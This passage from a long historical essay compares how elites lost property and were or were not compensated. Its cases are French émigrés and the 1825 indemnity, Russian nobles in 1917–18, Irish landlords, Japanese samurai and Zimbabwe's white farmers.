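| Lost after families bought land back | just under 16,000 | 13% |
| Net loss after nobles' other purchases | 7,500 | 6% |

The largest difference is between the amount of land the state seized and the amount it sold. Much of the unsold land was forest, which the state usually kept because forges, builders and the navy needed the wood. The dukes of Bouillon and Penthièvre had together owned 35,000 hectares, most of it woodland. By keeping the forests, the Republic unintentionally preserved them for the dukes' heirs.

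Relatives who had stayed in France also delayed the sales. They hid part of the property, disputed its division, or claimed dowries and widows' rights that had to come out of the estate first. Some wives divorced their absent husbands. In Champagne, the Baroness d'Aurillac did so in March 1793 to save her estate, and Callaway notes that she kept managing it until she died.

When a sale did go ahead, the family could often buy the land more cheaply than an outsider, because part of the price belonged to the family. The sisters of one émigré, Le Cornu de Chavannes, bought back a château and 319 hectares for 262,999 livres. The Republic was entitled only to their brother's share, so it received 59,364 livres, or 23 per cent of the price. Other families used agents or borrowed names, and some spent years buying back an estate one lot at a time.

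Bodinier finds it hard to explain how they paid for this, since the Eure's nobles owed more than a quarter of the value of their property. He suggests that some borrowed. The collapse of the currency probably helped them too, as it helped every other buyer. In 1796 the state began selling land without auctions for a new paper money that lost most of its value within months. Bodinier notes that families made particular use of these sales.

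Nobles also bought about 7,100 hectares of former Church and Crown land, nearly 16 per cent of what the state sold in the Eure. Only 94 nobles bought any, and ten of them bought more than half of this land. The biggest buyer, with 1,460 hectares, was Maupeou, a former chancellor of France whom Louis XVI had exiled to his château. Most nobles stayed away from the auctions during the most dangerous years. About a fifth of the land nobles bought was woods that the restored monarchy sold after 1815.

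A net loss of 6 per cent is therefore a fair summary for the nobility as a group, but not for the families whose land was sold. Maupeou's purchases did nothing for other nobles whose estates the state had sold, and Bodinier says that most of them recovered none of their land. His count of noble buyers also includes Napoleon, who bought the 646-hectare Navarre estate for Josephine in 1810. The 6 per cent figure leaves out feudal dues, furniture, silver and years of lost rent.

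### Amnesty, and the return of unsold land

Napoleon let most émigrés come home after he took power in 1799. A partial amnesty in October 1800 removed about 50,000 names from the list, and a general one on 26 April 1802 covered all but 1,000 people at most. His government eventually excluded only 200. Those who returned under the general amnesty had to accept ten years of police surveillance. As Carapella explains, an amnesty implied guilt, so Napoleon could forgive the émigrés without admitting that the revolutionaries had been wrong to punish them.

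Émigrés could generally recover property that the state had not sold, except the large forests and buildings in public use. They had to accept the rest as lost. *The Most Sacred Right of All* (Leuchter, 2017) quotes a clause of the 1802 amnesty that barred émigrés from challenging any earlier arrangement between the Republic and private individuals, including the division of their parents' estates.

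The Bourbon monarchy returned in 1814, after foreign armies had defeated Napoleon. Louis XVIII had been in exile for more than twenty years, but he did not try to take the confiscated land back from its buyers. Article 9 of his constitution, the Charter, made all property inviolable, "without any exception for those called national". In December 1814 a law gave former owners most of the confiscated property the state still held, including the forests. The heirs of the Duke of Bouillon recovered their woods in the Eure, but the state had already sold the family's other property there.

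Count Ferrand, the minister who presented this law, nearly undid the reassurance of Article 9 by praising the émigrés for their loyalty and hinting that the king regretted not being able to return more. The price of government bonds fell sharply over the following week. In the month the law passed, Marshal Macdonald, one of Napoleon's former commanders, proposed paying the émigrés about 12 million francs a year instead. Napoleon returned from Elba in March 1815, before parliament acted on the proposal.

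### The indemnity of 27 April 1825

Article 9 protected the buyers' ownership but not the price of their land. According to *Les biens des émigrés en débat sous la Restauration*, a study of the debate over émigré property, national property sold badly because buyers feared that extreme royalists would one day return it to its former owners. An indemnity could therefore help both the émigrés, who would receive money, and the new owners, whose land would gain value once nobody had a grievance against them.

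Joseph de Villèle, the head of the government, first tried to make the state's creditors pay for the indemnity. In 1824 he proposed that holders of 5 per cent government bonds either take their capital back or accept new bonds that paid less. This would have saved the state 28 to 30 million francs a year, about what the indemnity would cost. Many royalists objected to compensating one group of owners by cutting the income of another, and the Chamber of Peers rejected the bill by 128 to 98. In 1825 Villèle made the exchange voluntary. It saved only about 5.5 million francs a year, so taxpayers bore most of the indemnity's cost.

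The law of 27 April 1825 set aside new bonds with a face value of 1 billion francs, which would pay 3 per cent, or 30 million francs, a year. Officials worked out each award as follows:

1. If the sale records showed what the land had earned in 1790, they multiplied that income by 18.
2. If the records gave only a sale price, as they did for most land sold before June 1795, they converted the paper money into coin with a table of its value on the day of the auction.
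3. They subtracted any of the émigré's debts that the state had paid.
4. They gave the owner or the heirs bonds with a face value equal to the remainder, in five yearly instalments.

Suppose an estate had earned 1,000 francs in 1790 and the state had paid off 5,000 francs of the owner's debts. The owner was awarded 18,000 francs minus 5,000, or 13,000 francs in bonds, which paid 390 francs a year. Even an owner with no debts received only 540 francs a year for land that had earned 1,000. He could sell his bonds, but for less than their face value. At 75 francs per 100, the price the government used when it exchanged old bonds for new ones, his 18,000 francs in bonds were worth 13,500. Bodinier considers the official valuations careful and close to the real value of the land, but payment in these bonds made the compensation worth much less than the valuations.

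Leuchter puts the total awarded at 867 million francs, so critics exaggerated when they called it "the émigrés' billion". At 75 francs per 100 of face value, the bonds were worth about 650 million. The average claim brought in 1,377 francs a year, but heirs often shared a claim, in one case among 52 people, and the average person received 492 francs. The law paid nothing for furniture, silver or the rents émigrés lost while they were away.

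The largest award, about 17 million francs, went to the Duke of Orléans, who became king in 1830. The government seems to have treated him generously. In the department of the Eure, officials first set his award at 1,282,000 francs. It rose to 1,667,000 after the king ordered corrections, although the debts to be deducted came to more than 5 million. Another claimant there received 16 francs a year.

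André Gain, who wrote the most detailed history of the indemnity, concluded that it did not restore the émigrés' old position in the provinces. Few received enough to rebuild a large estate, and some preferred to live in town.

### Noble fortunes after the Revolution

France has taxed almost all inheritances since 1791, so its records show the wealth of the dead better than British probate does. In *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2006) collected the tax returns for everyone who died in Paris in about one year in ten from 1807 to 1902. They found that aristocrats' share of the largest estates rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and then fell. An earlier version of the paper dates the turning point to 1857.

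Piketty later used noble surnames to measure the change. People with these names always made up less than 2 per cent of those who died, but around 1780 they left half of the largest 0.1 per cent of Paris estates. Their share fell to a quarter by 1810, recovered to between 40 and 45 per cent under the monarchies of 1815 to 1848, and fell to about 10 per cent by the end of the century.

The recovery doesn't prove that noble families grew richer after 1815. Some had come back from abroad, and others may have moved to Paris to be near the court, so their estates would appear in the Paris records for the first time. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to nobility, because some commoners adopted names that sounded noble. Nobles who lived and died on their country estates are missing from the Paris records.

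The inheritance tax did not cover government bonds until 1850, so earlier estate records omit any indemnity bonds that families kept. Other rich Parisians also held government bonds, so it is unclear whether the omission makes the noble share look too large or too small.

The later decline came during a long period without confiscation, while industrial and financial fortunes were growing rapidly. Piketty estimates that the richest 1 per cent of Parisians held 49 per cent of the city's private wealth in 1810 and 67 per cent in 1910. French law also required parents to divide most of their property equally among their children, which made large estates harder to keep together than in Britain. Nobles could therefore have become a much smaller share of the very rich even if their own wealth had not fallen.

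### Why the buyers' titles held

In 1814 the buyers' claims to the land were about twenty years old. The king and many of his supporters believed the sales had been unjust, but the buyers kept the land, and the former owners waited another eleven years for partial compensation.

The sales were hard to reverse because there were so many buyers. In the Eure, about 7,000 people bought Church and Crown land, compared with 390 owners on Bodinier's list of émigrés and condemned. Across France the state sold more than 1.1 million lots. Taking back even the émigrés' share would have meant evicting families all over the country, and buyers of Church land would have wondered whether they were next. Fear of losing this land was one reason many peasants welcomed Napoleon's return in 1815.

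Many of the buyers were also influential. In the Eure, the middle class bought more than half of the land and peasants only about a third. Under the Charter, only men who paid at least 300 francs a year in direct taxes could vote, which excluded almost all peasants but included many of the larger buyers.

Finley and colleagues found other signs that the auctions favoured people with money. Among the 194 districts they compared, those where the state had sold more Church land had higher wheat yields in 1841 and 1852, less fallow land and more makers of drainage pipes nearby. By 1862 they also had larger farms and more unequal landholding. Other districts' yields caught up later in the century. France carried out no systematic farm survey before 1841, so researchers cannot check directly whether these districts were already more productive in 1789. Franck and Stelios Michalopoulos had earlier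 found that land became more equally divided where more people had emigrated, so the results for Church land may not hold for the émigrés' estates.

The buyers of national property included nobles and committed royalists, as well as Benjamin Constant, the liberal deputy who defended the purchasers in parliament. By 1825 much of the land had passed by sale or inheritance to people who had taken no part in the original auctions. Even Nicolas Bergasse, a royalist lawyer who had at first demanded that the émigrés get their land back, accepted by 1821 that they should receive money instead.

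Some deputies still argued that the émigrés were the legal owners and that Article 9 protected only the buyers' possession of the land. Constant replied that if he wanted to throw the country into turmoil, he would tell many active and powerful people that their property was illegitimate and then ask them to trust a promise to leave it alone. His argument helps explain why Article 9 held, since the king had made that promise to buyers who were strong enough to punish him for breaking it.

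The émigrés had been in a much weaker position in 1793. They were few, they had left their estates and local allies behind, and the war made it easy to treat them all as traitors. They received compensation only after foreign armies had restored the monarchy and royalists had won a large majority in parliament. In 1830, 1848 and 1851, after the royalists had lost that majority, governments considered making the émigrés repay the indemnity, but none did.

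## Russia: expropriation without payment, and what survived it

Russian nobles had already given up land for payment once before the Revolution. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs and let them take over part of the land they farmed, and the state paid the nobles for that land. In 1906 members of Russia's first parliament proposed buying out estate land again, but the government refused. In 1917 and 1918 the nobles lost the rest of their land and most of their other property without payment.

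### The buy-out that followed the end of serfdom

Officially, the state paid only for the land, not for the serfs. It set the price at 16⅔ times the yearly rent that a household owed its lord. If a household owed 10 roubles a year, its land cost 167 roubles. The state usually paid the lord 80 per cent of this, or 133 roubles, mainly in bonds that yielded about 5 per cent. The household then owed the state 8 roubles a year for 49 years. It also owed the lord the other 33 roubles, unless he had forced it to buy the land, in which case he lost that money.

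The bonds brought the lord less than 7 roubles a year instead of his former 10, and he might not receive all of them, because the state first deducted what he owed to its banks. By 1871 these deductions had taken nearly half of the money it had awarded. But the price was generous. The statistician A. E. Lositsky later estimated that peasants were charged 867 million roubles for land worth about 650 million on the market. The former serfs had to pay the extra third, which in effect compensated the lords for the unpaid labour they had lost.

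After the reform, nobles in European Russia owned about 87 million *desyatinas* (235 million acres), but by 1914 they had little more than 40 million. Some had sold to pay their debts. The historian Seymour Becker argued that many others sold by choice, because land prices had risen several times over and they preferred careers and investments in the towns. Peasants bought much of this land, often with loans from a state bank.

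### The offer that the government refused in 1906

In 1905, after a lost war with Japan and a general strike, Nicholas II promised an elected parliament, the Duma. Peasants attacked estates across the country that autumn. In a speech that Bilokin quotes in *The landed gentry*, Lenin said they had burned down up to 2,000 estates, about one in fifteen.

Some men close to the tsar were frightened enough to consider compulsory land sales. Sergei Witte, then prime minister, recalled that General Dmitry Trepov was ready to give away half his land for nothing because he saw no other way to keep the rest. Witte's agriculture minister, Nikolai Kutler, drafted a plan to make landowners sell some of their land to peasants. By early 1906 troops had suppressed most of the unrest. The tsar rejected the plan and dismissed Kutler.

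The Duma met in May 1906. Its largest party, the liberal Constitutional Democrats, proposed that the state take private land above a certain amount and pay a "fair" price for it. They would base the price on what the land normally earned, which was less than the rents desperate peasants would pay. The Trudoviks, a group of mostly peasant deputies, wanted to take all land beyond what an owner's family could farm with its own labour. Their bill also had the state compensate private owners. The government answered that compulsory transfer was "absolutely inadmissible", and in July, after ten weeks, the tsar dissolved the Duma.

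Voters elected a second Duma in early 1907 that was further to the left. The tsar dismissed it in June, and *The Politics of Reform*, an account of the government's land policy, treats this as the more fateful step because he changed the election rules at the same time. Under the new law, according to *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914*, one landowner's vote counted as much as the votes of 261 peasants. The change took back much of what the tsar had conceded under threat, now that the threat had passed. His own constitution, barely a year old, forbade him to change the electoral law without the Duma's consent.

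Organized landowners had moved in the same direction. The elected district assemblies, the *zemstva*, had long been a base for liberal nobles, but *Zemstvo and Revolution* describes a "gentry reaction" in them between 1905 and 1907. Conservative nobles also formed a national body, the United Nobility, whose organizers readily admitted its purpose was to fight revolution.

The new prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, let peasants withdraw their plots from the village commune, which periodically redistributed land among its households, and own them privately. He offered this instead of the nobles' land, hoping that peasants who owned farms would defend everyone's property.

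While the army was still loyal, a landowner who expected to keep nearly all his property had good reason to refuse a compulsory sale, even if he fully trusted the buyers, but he was wrong to expect the army to stay loyal.

### What the state took in 1917 and 1918

The tsar abdicated in March 1917, during the First World War. The Provisional Government that replaced him wanted to leave land reform to an elected Constituent Assembly, but peasants did not wait. They stopped paying rent, grazed their animals on estate meadows and cut timber, and by the autumn they were dividing fields, driving out owners and burning manor houses. Most soldiers were peasants, and many deserted to secure a share of the land.

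The day after the Bolsheviks seized power in November, the Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *Decree on the Land* (1917) abolished landlords' ownership "forthwith without any compensation". It covered the estates of landlords, the Crown and the Church, including their buildings, animals and tools, but not the land of ordinary peasants and Cossacks. People who lost property could claim public support only while they adapted to their new life. The decree adopted demands drawn from 242 local peasant mandates, which would have permanently ended private landownership and banned the sale and lease of land and the use of hired labour. A law of February 1918, *Socializing the Land*, ruled out any compensation to former owners, "open or secret".

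The peasant demands had appeared in print in August, before the Bolsheviks took power. Their editors sympathized with the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party that had long wanted to abolish private landownership, and so probably made the demands more uniform. But that party then won the most votes in the election to the Constituent Assembly, while the Constitutional Democrats, who still favoured compensating landowners, won less than 5 per cent. At its only session, in January 1918, the Assembly approved a land law that also gave owners no compensation, before the Bolsheviks closed it. Landowners would therefore probably have lost their estates without compensation even if the Bolsheviks had respected the election result.

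The Bolsheviks then took other kinds of property, which merchants and industrialists owned as well as nobles. In November 1917 the Central Executive Committee and the Council of People's Commissars issued *Abolition of Estates and Ranks* (1917), which ended the legal estates, the hereditary categories in Russian law such as noble, merchant and peasant. Princes and counts became citizens like everyone else, and the property of noble associations went to the *zemstva*.

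On 27 December the Central Executive Committee's *Nationalization of Banks* (1917) made banking a state monopoly and merged the private banks into the state bank. On the same day the *Decree on Safe Deposit Boxes* (1917) ordered box holders to come to the bank with their keys. Officials would move any cash into the holder's account and confiscate gold coins and bars. Early in 1918 the government annulled all bank shares. Owners who did not hand over their shares or report where they were within two weeks would lose all their property.

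The *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled the debts of earlier governments, backdated to December 1917. It let people of small means exchange up to 10,000 roubles of domestic bonds for a new Soviet loan, and it formally protected deposits in state savings banks. But local commissions decided who counted as having small means and could cancel even modest savings they judged "unearned". The Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans* puts the cancelled debt at 60 billion roubles, 44 billion of it domestic. The true figure was lower, because the 60 billion included short-term treasury notes that the decree left in circulation as money. Inflation soon made those notes nearly worthless.

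This decree meant that Russian landowners could not save their wealth by selling land and buying securities, as many British landowners did. A Russian family that had sold its land in 1910 and bought government bonds lost the bonds less than three months after its neighbours lost their estates.

In August 1918 the Central Executive Committee's *Abolition of Private Real Estate* (1918) ended private ownership of all urban land. In towns of 10,000 people or more, it also ended private ownership of buildings worth more than a limit set by local authorities. A former owner could stay on as a tenant and pay the same rent as anyone else. If he could not work and had nothing else to live on, he could receive up to 10,000 roubles.

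The July 1918 constitution of the new republic, the RSFSR, made "expropriation of the bourgeoisie" one of the main objectives of fiscal policy. It also denied the vote to people who lived on interest, profits or rent, or who employed others for profit. It excluded no one for noble birth except the imperial family, so a noble who took a job could in principle vote. Amendments in 1924 and 1926 changed this by excluding people for how they had lived before the Revolution.

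Soviet elections offered no real choice, so losing the vote mattered mainly because of the penalties that came with it. Rendle explains in *The Problems of 'Becoming Soviet'*, a study based on the memoirs of former nobles, that people without the vote paid higher taxes and were more likely to lose jobs, housing, rations and places at school. Between a quarter and a half of those who appealed got their rights back. Few nobles appealed, because they could not easily dispute who their parents were.

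### The landowners who stayed, and those who fled

About 11 or 12 per cent of landowners were still on their old estates in the mid-1920s, some even in their manor houses. The government had allowed former landlords with no record of opposing it to farm an allotment without hired labour, often because the village commune had agreed. Some peasants who had divided up an estate were evidently willing to leave its former owner a share.

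A decree of 20 March 1925 ended this arrangement. In the passages that Bilokin translates, the government complained that former landlords farmed badly, agitated against it and kept alive peasants' "humility and fear of the landlord". Officials were to evict them all by 1 January 1926, starting in the border provinces, but enforcement was slower. Nikitina's *Soviet Power and Former Landowners in 1917–1927* traces the evictions in Kaluga and Tula provinces into 1927. Rendle reports that up to 40 per cent of the remaining landowners kept land until the state forced peasants into collective farms at the end of the decade. They were at most about 5 per cent of the original landowners, and each had only a plot to work.

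Others made a living from their education. In the 1920s about 35 per cent of the leading officials in the agriculture ministry had noble backgrounds, because the state could not find enough trained people elsewhere. The shortage gave nobles some protection while it lasted, but in 1928 the government removed many of them. In Leningrad in 1935, after the murder of the city's party leader, the police targeted 4,833 heads of families as "former people", a term for those who had been privileged before 1917. They included 1,434 nobles, 67 of them princes. One prince worked at a milk plant and another painted houses.

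Between one and two million people left Russia during the Revolution and the civil war, and most of them were not nobles. They could keep only what they could carry or already had abroad. Prince Felix Yusupov, whose family was among the richest in the empire, got out with jewels and two Rembrandts, and sold the paintings in 1921 for £100,000. The family had also hidden valuables in the walls of its Moscow palace, but Soviet officials found them in 1925. Most exiles had nothing comparable. Irina Elenevskaia, one of the nobles in Rendle's study, sold her uncle's furniture to help pay for her family's escape to Finland.

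The French émigrés received compensation after foreign armies restored their king. Russia's monarchy was never restored, and the government that replaced the Soviet Union in 1991 did not return estates or pay for them. Foreign holders of tsarist bonds did slightly better because their governments could bargain for them. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what French investors had lost.

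### What families kept without property

Nobles who lost their property by decree still had their languages, mathematics and habit of study. In 1930 a Moscow institute refused a place to Lidiia Zemlianin, the daughter of a tsarist officer. She worked as a seamstress for five years, went to night school, and then entered university as a "worker" to study geology. There she met her husband, another noble, who had mined coal to gain the same status.

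The political scientist Tomila Lankina argues in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* (2022) that such families were common enough to shape Soviet society. She studies the "educated estates", her term for nobles, clergy, merchants and the *meshchane*, ordinary townspeople such as small traders and craftsmen. Her evidence includes archives, interviews with descendants, reconstructed social networks and statistical comparisons between regions. She finds that descendants of these groups became the core of the Soviet professions in medicine, science, education and engineering. According to *Democracy for the Democrats*, a review of the book, her statistics show that places with a larger share of educated estates before 1917 had more competitive elections and freer media after 1991.

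*The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, a related article, argues for comparing places within one country because they share the same national laws. Lankina also looks at the Volga Germans, whom Stalin's government deported in 1941. Where the government removed the whole community, the link between the old social structure and later democracy disappears. This suggests that the legacy passed through families and did not simply come from the location, although a deportation changes much else about a district.

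The book gives less support to the idea that the old ruling class survived. Stanford FSI's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia*, a summary of a talk by Lankina, puts peasants at 77 per cent of the population before the Revolution and the *meshchane* (townspeople) at 10 per cent. Nobles were about 1.5 per cent, so in the group she studies they were outnumbered nearly seven to one by townspeople who had never governed Russia. Competitive elections in a district are also not evidence of what any family owns.

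Family histories can also make a profession look more hereditary than it was. A researcher who starts with a Soviet surgeon may find a tsarist surgeon in the family, even if most of the surgeon's colleagues were the children of peasants. A better test would count how many of a medical school's graduates in, say, 1930, 1950 and 1970 came from each of the old legal estates.

Alesina and colleagues avoid this problem in China by starting with the whole rural elite. They find a 16 per cent income advantage among the grandchildren, which is probably the best available guide to what a family can recover after a Communist revolution. But this result covers only families who stayed in the country and had surviving descendants there.

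In 1860, just before the American Civil War, enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the South, and 21 per cent of white households owned them. Emancipation freed them without compensation to their owners, except in the District of Columbia. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to trace what happened to the slaveholders' families.

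Ager and colleagues compared white households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held their wealth in different forms. Many individual slaveholders are hard to match in the census, so the main comparison was between households whose surnames were common among large slaveholders in their county and households whose surnames were not. In a 2019 version of the study, they describe matching about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census, 350,000 sons to the 1900 census and 130,000 grandsons to the 1940 census.

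At the 95th percentile of wealth, households with slaveholder surnames had about 14 per cent less in 1870 than their counterparts. The loss to actual slaveholders must have been larger, because a surname is only a rough sign of who owned people. The sons had almost caught up by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. The sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less, so Ager and colleagues think marriage and connections helped. They doubt that business skill was the main reason, partly because the recovery was similar in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants and manufacturers.

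The sons caught up with other Southern families, who had also become much poorer, so calling this a "recovery" can mislead. In 1870, white Southerners in the top half of the wealth distribution had at least 50 per cent less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that gap was still visible among their sons in 1900, and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the figures for 1900 are estimates based on a man's occupation and where he lived. They would not show a difference between two farmers in the same county, even if one owned ten times as much land as the other.

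The slaveholders also kept most of their land, because plans to redistribute the great estates had failed by 1866, and they soon regained control of state governments. Russian nobles neither kept their land nor regained power. The American study therefore shows that a rich family can replace one large asset when it keeps others, which is much easier than starting again with none.

As a ruling class, the Russian nobility did not survive. Some of its descendants had better jobs than their neighbours.

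### Why nothing protected Russian landowners

Long before 1917, many peasants rejected the nobles' title to the land because they believed it belonged to those who worked it. They also believed that the reform of 1861 had made them pay for fields that were already theirs. Landowners therefore needed soldiers to protect them from the peasants. They lost buildings and crops in 1905 but kept their estates until 1917, when they lost everything, mainly because the army had collapsed and would no longer protect them.

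The effect of the war is harder to separate from that of the army's collapse, because the war largely caused the collapse. Germany also lost the First World War and its monarchy, but its eastern landowners kept most of their estates through the 1920s, so defeat alone was not enough to ruin a landed class. German officers still commanded troops who were willing to put down a revolution, and German farmers had not begun to divide up the estates themselves.

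Nobles lost their land and their other property for different reasons. Peasants and the largest elected party wanted the estates taken without payment, whoever governed. No similar popular movement sought to cancel government bonds or empty safe deposit boxes. The Bolsheviks took those measures because of their programme and their need for money, so a different government might have let nobles keep their savings and town houses.

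A deal in 1906 might have saved the landowners, but it is hard to be sure. The peasant deputies of that year accepted that the state should pay for private land, while peasants no longer accepted this in their mandates by 1917. Peasants also learned from the refusal of a deal, and then from the electoral law of 1907, that they would get nothing through parliament. That law reduced the representation of restless people, much as officials had done district by district in 1864.

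Former serfs had hated the payments for the land they received after 1861 and fallen far behind with them, and the government had to cancel the remainder from 1907. A second buy-out might have caused the same resentment if peasants had to fund it. Nobles sold about half their land privately in the five decades before the war, but this did not reconcile the peasants either, and in 1917 they also seized farms from neighbours who had left the commune under Stolypin's reform. If the state had paid the nobles in bonds in 1906 and the Revolution had still come, the Bolsheviks would have cancelled those bonds in 1918. The buy-out could have saved the nobles' wealth only if it had prevented the Revolution or if they had moved the money abroad in time.

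The landowners' side eventually made a similar offer. In June 1920 General Pyotr Wrangel, the last major commander of the anti-Bolshevik White armies, issued a law that let peasants keep most of the estate land they had occupied. In return they would pay the state a fifth of an average harvest each year for 25 years, which it would use to compensate the owners. By then Wrangel controlled little more than Crimea, and in November his army left by sea.

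## Buy-outs and property guarantees agreed in advance

Wrangel offered his buy-out when he had almost nothing left to bargain with. In four other countries, governments set explicit terms for an old elite's property before the elite lost power or within a few decades afterward. Irish landlords received cash, Japan's samurai government bonds, and white landowners in Zimbabwe and South Africa constitutional guarantees.

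### Ireland: cash from the British Treasury

In 1870 about 97 per cent of Irish farmers were tenants, and about 750 families owned half the country. Most landlords were Protestant and most tenants were Catholic. From 1879 tenants organized to withhold rent, and an 1881 law let courts set rents, which the courts cut by about a fifth. Irish nationalists won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats in Parliament in 1885, and elected councils took over county government in 1899. By then the landlords had little power left in Ireland, but they still had allies in the Conservative government in London and in the House of Lords.

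Four landlord representatives and four tenant representatives met in Dublin in December 1902 and agreed on the outline of a sale. George Wyndham, the minister for Ireland, turned the outline into law the next year. The Treasury would pay the landlord in cash, and the tenant would repay the state 3.25 per cent of the price each year for 68½ years. The state also gave the landlord a bonus of 12 per cent of the price, which the tenant did not have to repay.

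Suppose a farmer paid £100 a year in rent and agreed to buy the farm for £75 a year. The yearly payments were 3.25 per cent of the price, so the landlord received £2,308, plus a bonus of £277. If he invested the total at 3.5 per cent, it brought in about £90 a year, roughly what he had kept of the rent after collection costs. The farmer paid a quarter less than before and would eventually own the farm. Even before the bonus, the price was 23 times the yearly rent, compared with the 17 or 18 times that earlier buyers had typically paid.

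Both sides could gain because the British state borrowed at around 3 per cent, while Irish rents were so insecure that buyers would pay little for them. Taxpayers covered the bonus and took on the risk that the farmers would stop paying.

Once Irish landlords had their cash, they did not need anyone to enforce the promise to pay them. Raising the cash was difficult because the Treasury sold stock to get it, and the price of the stock fell as it sold more. A 1909 law therefore switched payment for new sales to stock, and fewer landlords chose to sell. By the early 1920s, tenants had bought about 11.5 million of Ireland's 20 million acres under the British land laws. In 1923, the newly independent Irish Free State forced most of the remaining landlords to sell at lower prices, paying them in its own bonds, which Britain guaranteed.

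In 1932 a new Irish government under Éamon de Valera stopped sending Britain the farmers' repayments, which had been worth about £3 million a year. Britain retaliated with duties on Irish cattle, and in 1938 it accepted £10 million to settle the dispute. The landlords lost nothing by this default because the Treasury had paid them decades earlier.

The landlords usually kept their houses and home farms, though creditors took part of the money from many sales. Arsonists, mostly republicans, burned about 275 country houses between 1920 and 1923, by the historian Terence Dooley's count. Inflation also hurt landlords badly. One who put his money into British government stock in 1904 had lost more than three-quarters of its purchasing power by 1920.

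### Japan: bonds from a government of former samurai

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, made up 5 or 6 per cent of the population with their families. Most lived on a rice stipend from their lord. In 1868 samurai from a few domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the emperor's name. They abolished the domains in 1871, and the national government took over the stipends, which made up about a third of its spending. After it introduced conscription in 1873, it had no military need for most of the samurai it was paying.

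The government first offered to exchange stipends for cash and bonds. Too few samurai accepted, and in August 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds. The table shows the terms for hereditary stipends.

| Yearly stipend | Face value of bond, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Yearly interest as a share of the stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25–38% |
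| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47–66% |
| Under 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81–98% |
| Stipends that the holder had been free to sell | 10 | 10% | 100% |

The scale favoured people with small stipends, but those stipends were already tiny, partly because the domains had cut them before 1871. About 262,000 people received an average of about 415 yen each in 7 per cent bonds. The interest came to 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, about a third of a Tokyo labourer's wage. The 519 people with the largest stipends, mainly former lords, gave up a much larger share of their income but received bonds worth about 60,000 yen each.

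Nobody outside Japan guaranteed the bonds. The government kept its promise for thirty years, paying the interest and redeeming bonds chosen by lot until it had repaid them all in 1906. But it printed money to pay for a war in 1877, and new banks issued notes backed by the samurai's own bonds. The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so the interest bought about half as much rice. Prices fell after 1881, but samurai who had already sold their bonds did not benefit.

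The war of 1877 was a samurai revolt led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868 but had since left the government. He had about 30,000 men from Satsuma, and the government's largely conscript army took more than seven months to defeat them. The recent loss of the stipends certainly added to the anger, but the ban on wearing swords, the domain's loss of independence and Saigō's quarrel with his former colleagues probably mattered at least as much. Most of the 10 per cent bonds, which replaced the holder's whole income, went to people in Satsuma, and most samurai in regions with worse terms never rebelled.

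The richest former lords pooled their bonds to found a bank in 1877 and later invested in railways. By 1880 nobles and samurai together owned about three-quarters of the capital of Japan's national banks. Many ordinary samurai sold their bonds to cover living expenses or lost the money in business, and the successful ones were usually officials, teachers or army officers. The great noble fortunes lasted until after the Second World War, when the government taxed the largest at up to 90 per cent and a new constitution abolished the peerage.

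### Zimbabwe: a guarantee for ten years

Rhodesia's white settlers, about 5 per cent of its people, declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. By 1979 they were losing a guerrilla war that had killed more than 20,000 people. About 6,000 white farmers owned close to 40 per cent of the land, including much of the best. That autumn Britain brought the white-backed government and the guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, to a conference at Lancaster House in London.

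The constitution they agreed on reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites for seven years. It also allowed the new state, Zimbabwe, to force the sale of farmland for resettlement only if the owner was not fully using it. The state had to pay promptly and in full, and the owner could take the money abroad. For ten years, Parliament could change this clause only by a unanimous vote of the lower house. The dispute over land nearly broke up the conference, and the guerrilla leaders gave way after Britain and the United States offered to help pay for purchases. Neither country named a sum, and Britain eventually paid about £44 million.

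Britain had no means of enforcing the property clause after Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, but Mugabe's government respected it for the full ten years. In 1990 Zimbabwe's parliament amended the clause so that the state could buy any farm at a price the state considered fair. The government made little use of this power for another decade. Many of the farmers who later lost their land had bought it after independence, often with a certificate confirming that the state did not want it.

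In February 2000 Zimbabwe's voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. Within days, veterans of the guerrilla war began occupying white-owned farms, with official support. In April Parliament amended the existing constitution to make Britain responsible for paying for the land, and Zimbabwe only for improvements such as buildings and dams. Around 4,000 farmers lost their farms over the next few years, and hundreds of thousands of farm workers lost their jobs and often their homes.

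Mugabe's party faced its first serious electoral challenge, from the Movement for Democratic Change. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) uses Zimbabwe as its example of why a ruler in this position gains by handing out land. In the paper's model, the ruler does not tax incomes, but a democracy would tax them fully and share the money equally, so everyone would end up with the average income.

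Suppose the average person's land yields 10 a year. A member of the ruling elite whose land yields 20 would lose 10 under democracy. If the ruler gives him land that yields 10 more, he would lose 20, so he has a stronger reason to defend the regime. A small farmer whose land yields 4 would gain 6 from democracy. Giving him land that yields 3 more would halve that gain, so he would have less reason to oppose the regime. The ruler can weaken the opposition with either gift, and Davies and colleagues find that his best choice may leave land even more unequally divided. The elite here are the Black landholders who took over large farms. The model treats the white farmers only as a source of land and leaves out what their exports were worth to the country.

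Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled against the farm seizures in late 2000, but the government forced the chief justice to retire and appointed new judges, who approved the seizures. In 2008 a tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a group of neighbouring states, also ruled for the farmers. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the group's presidents suspended the tribunal.

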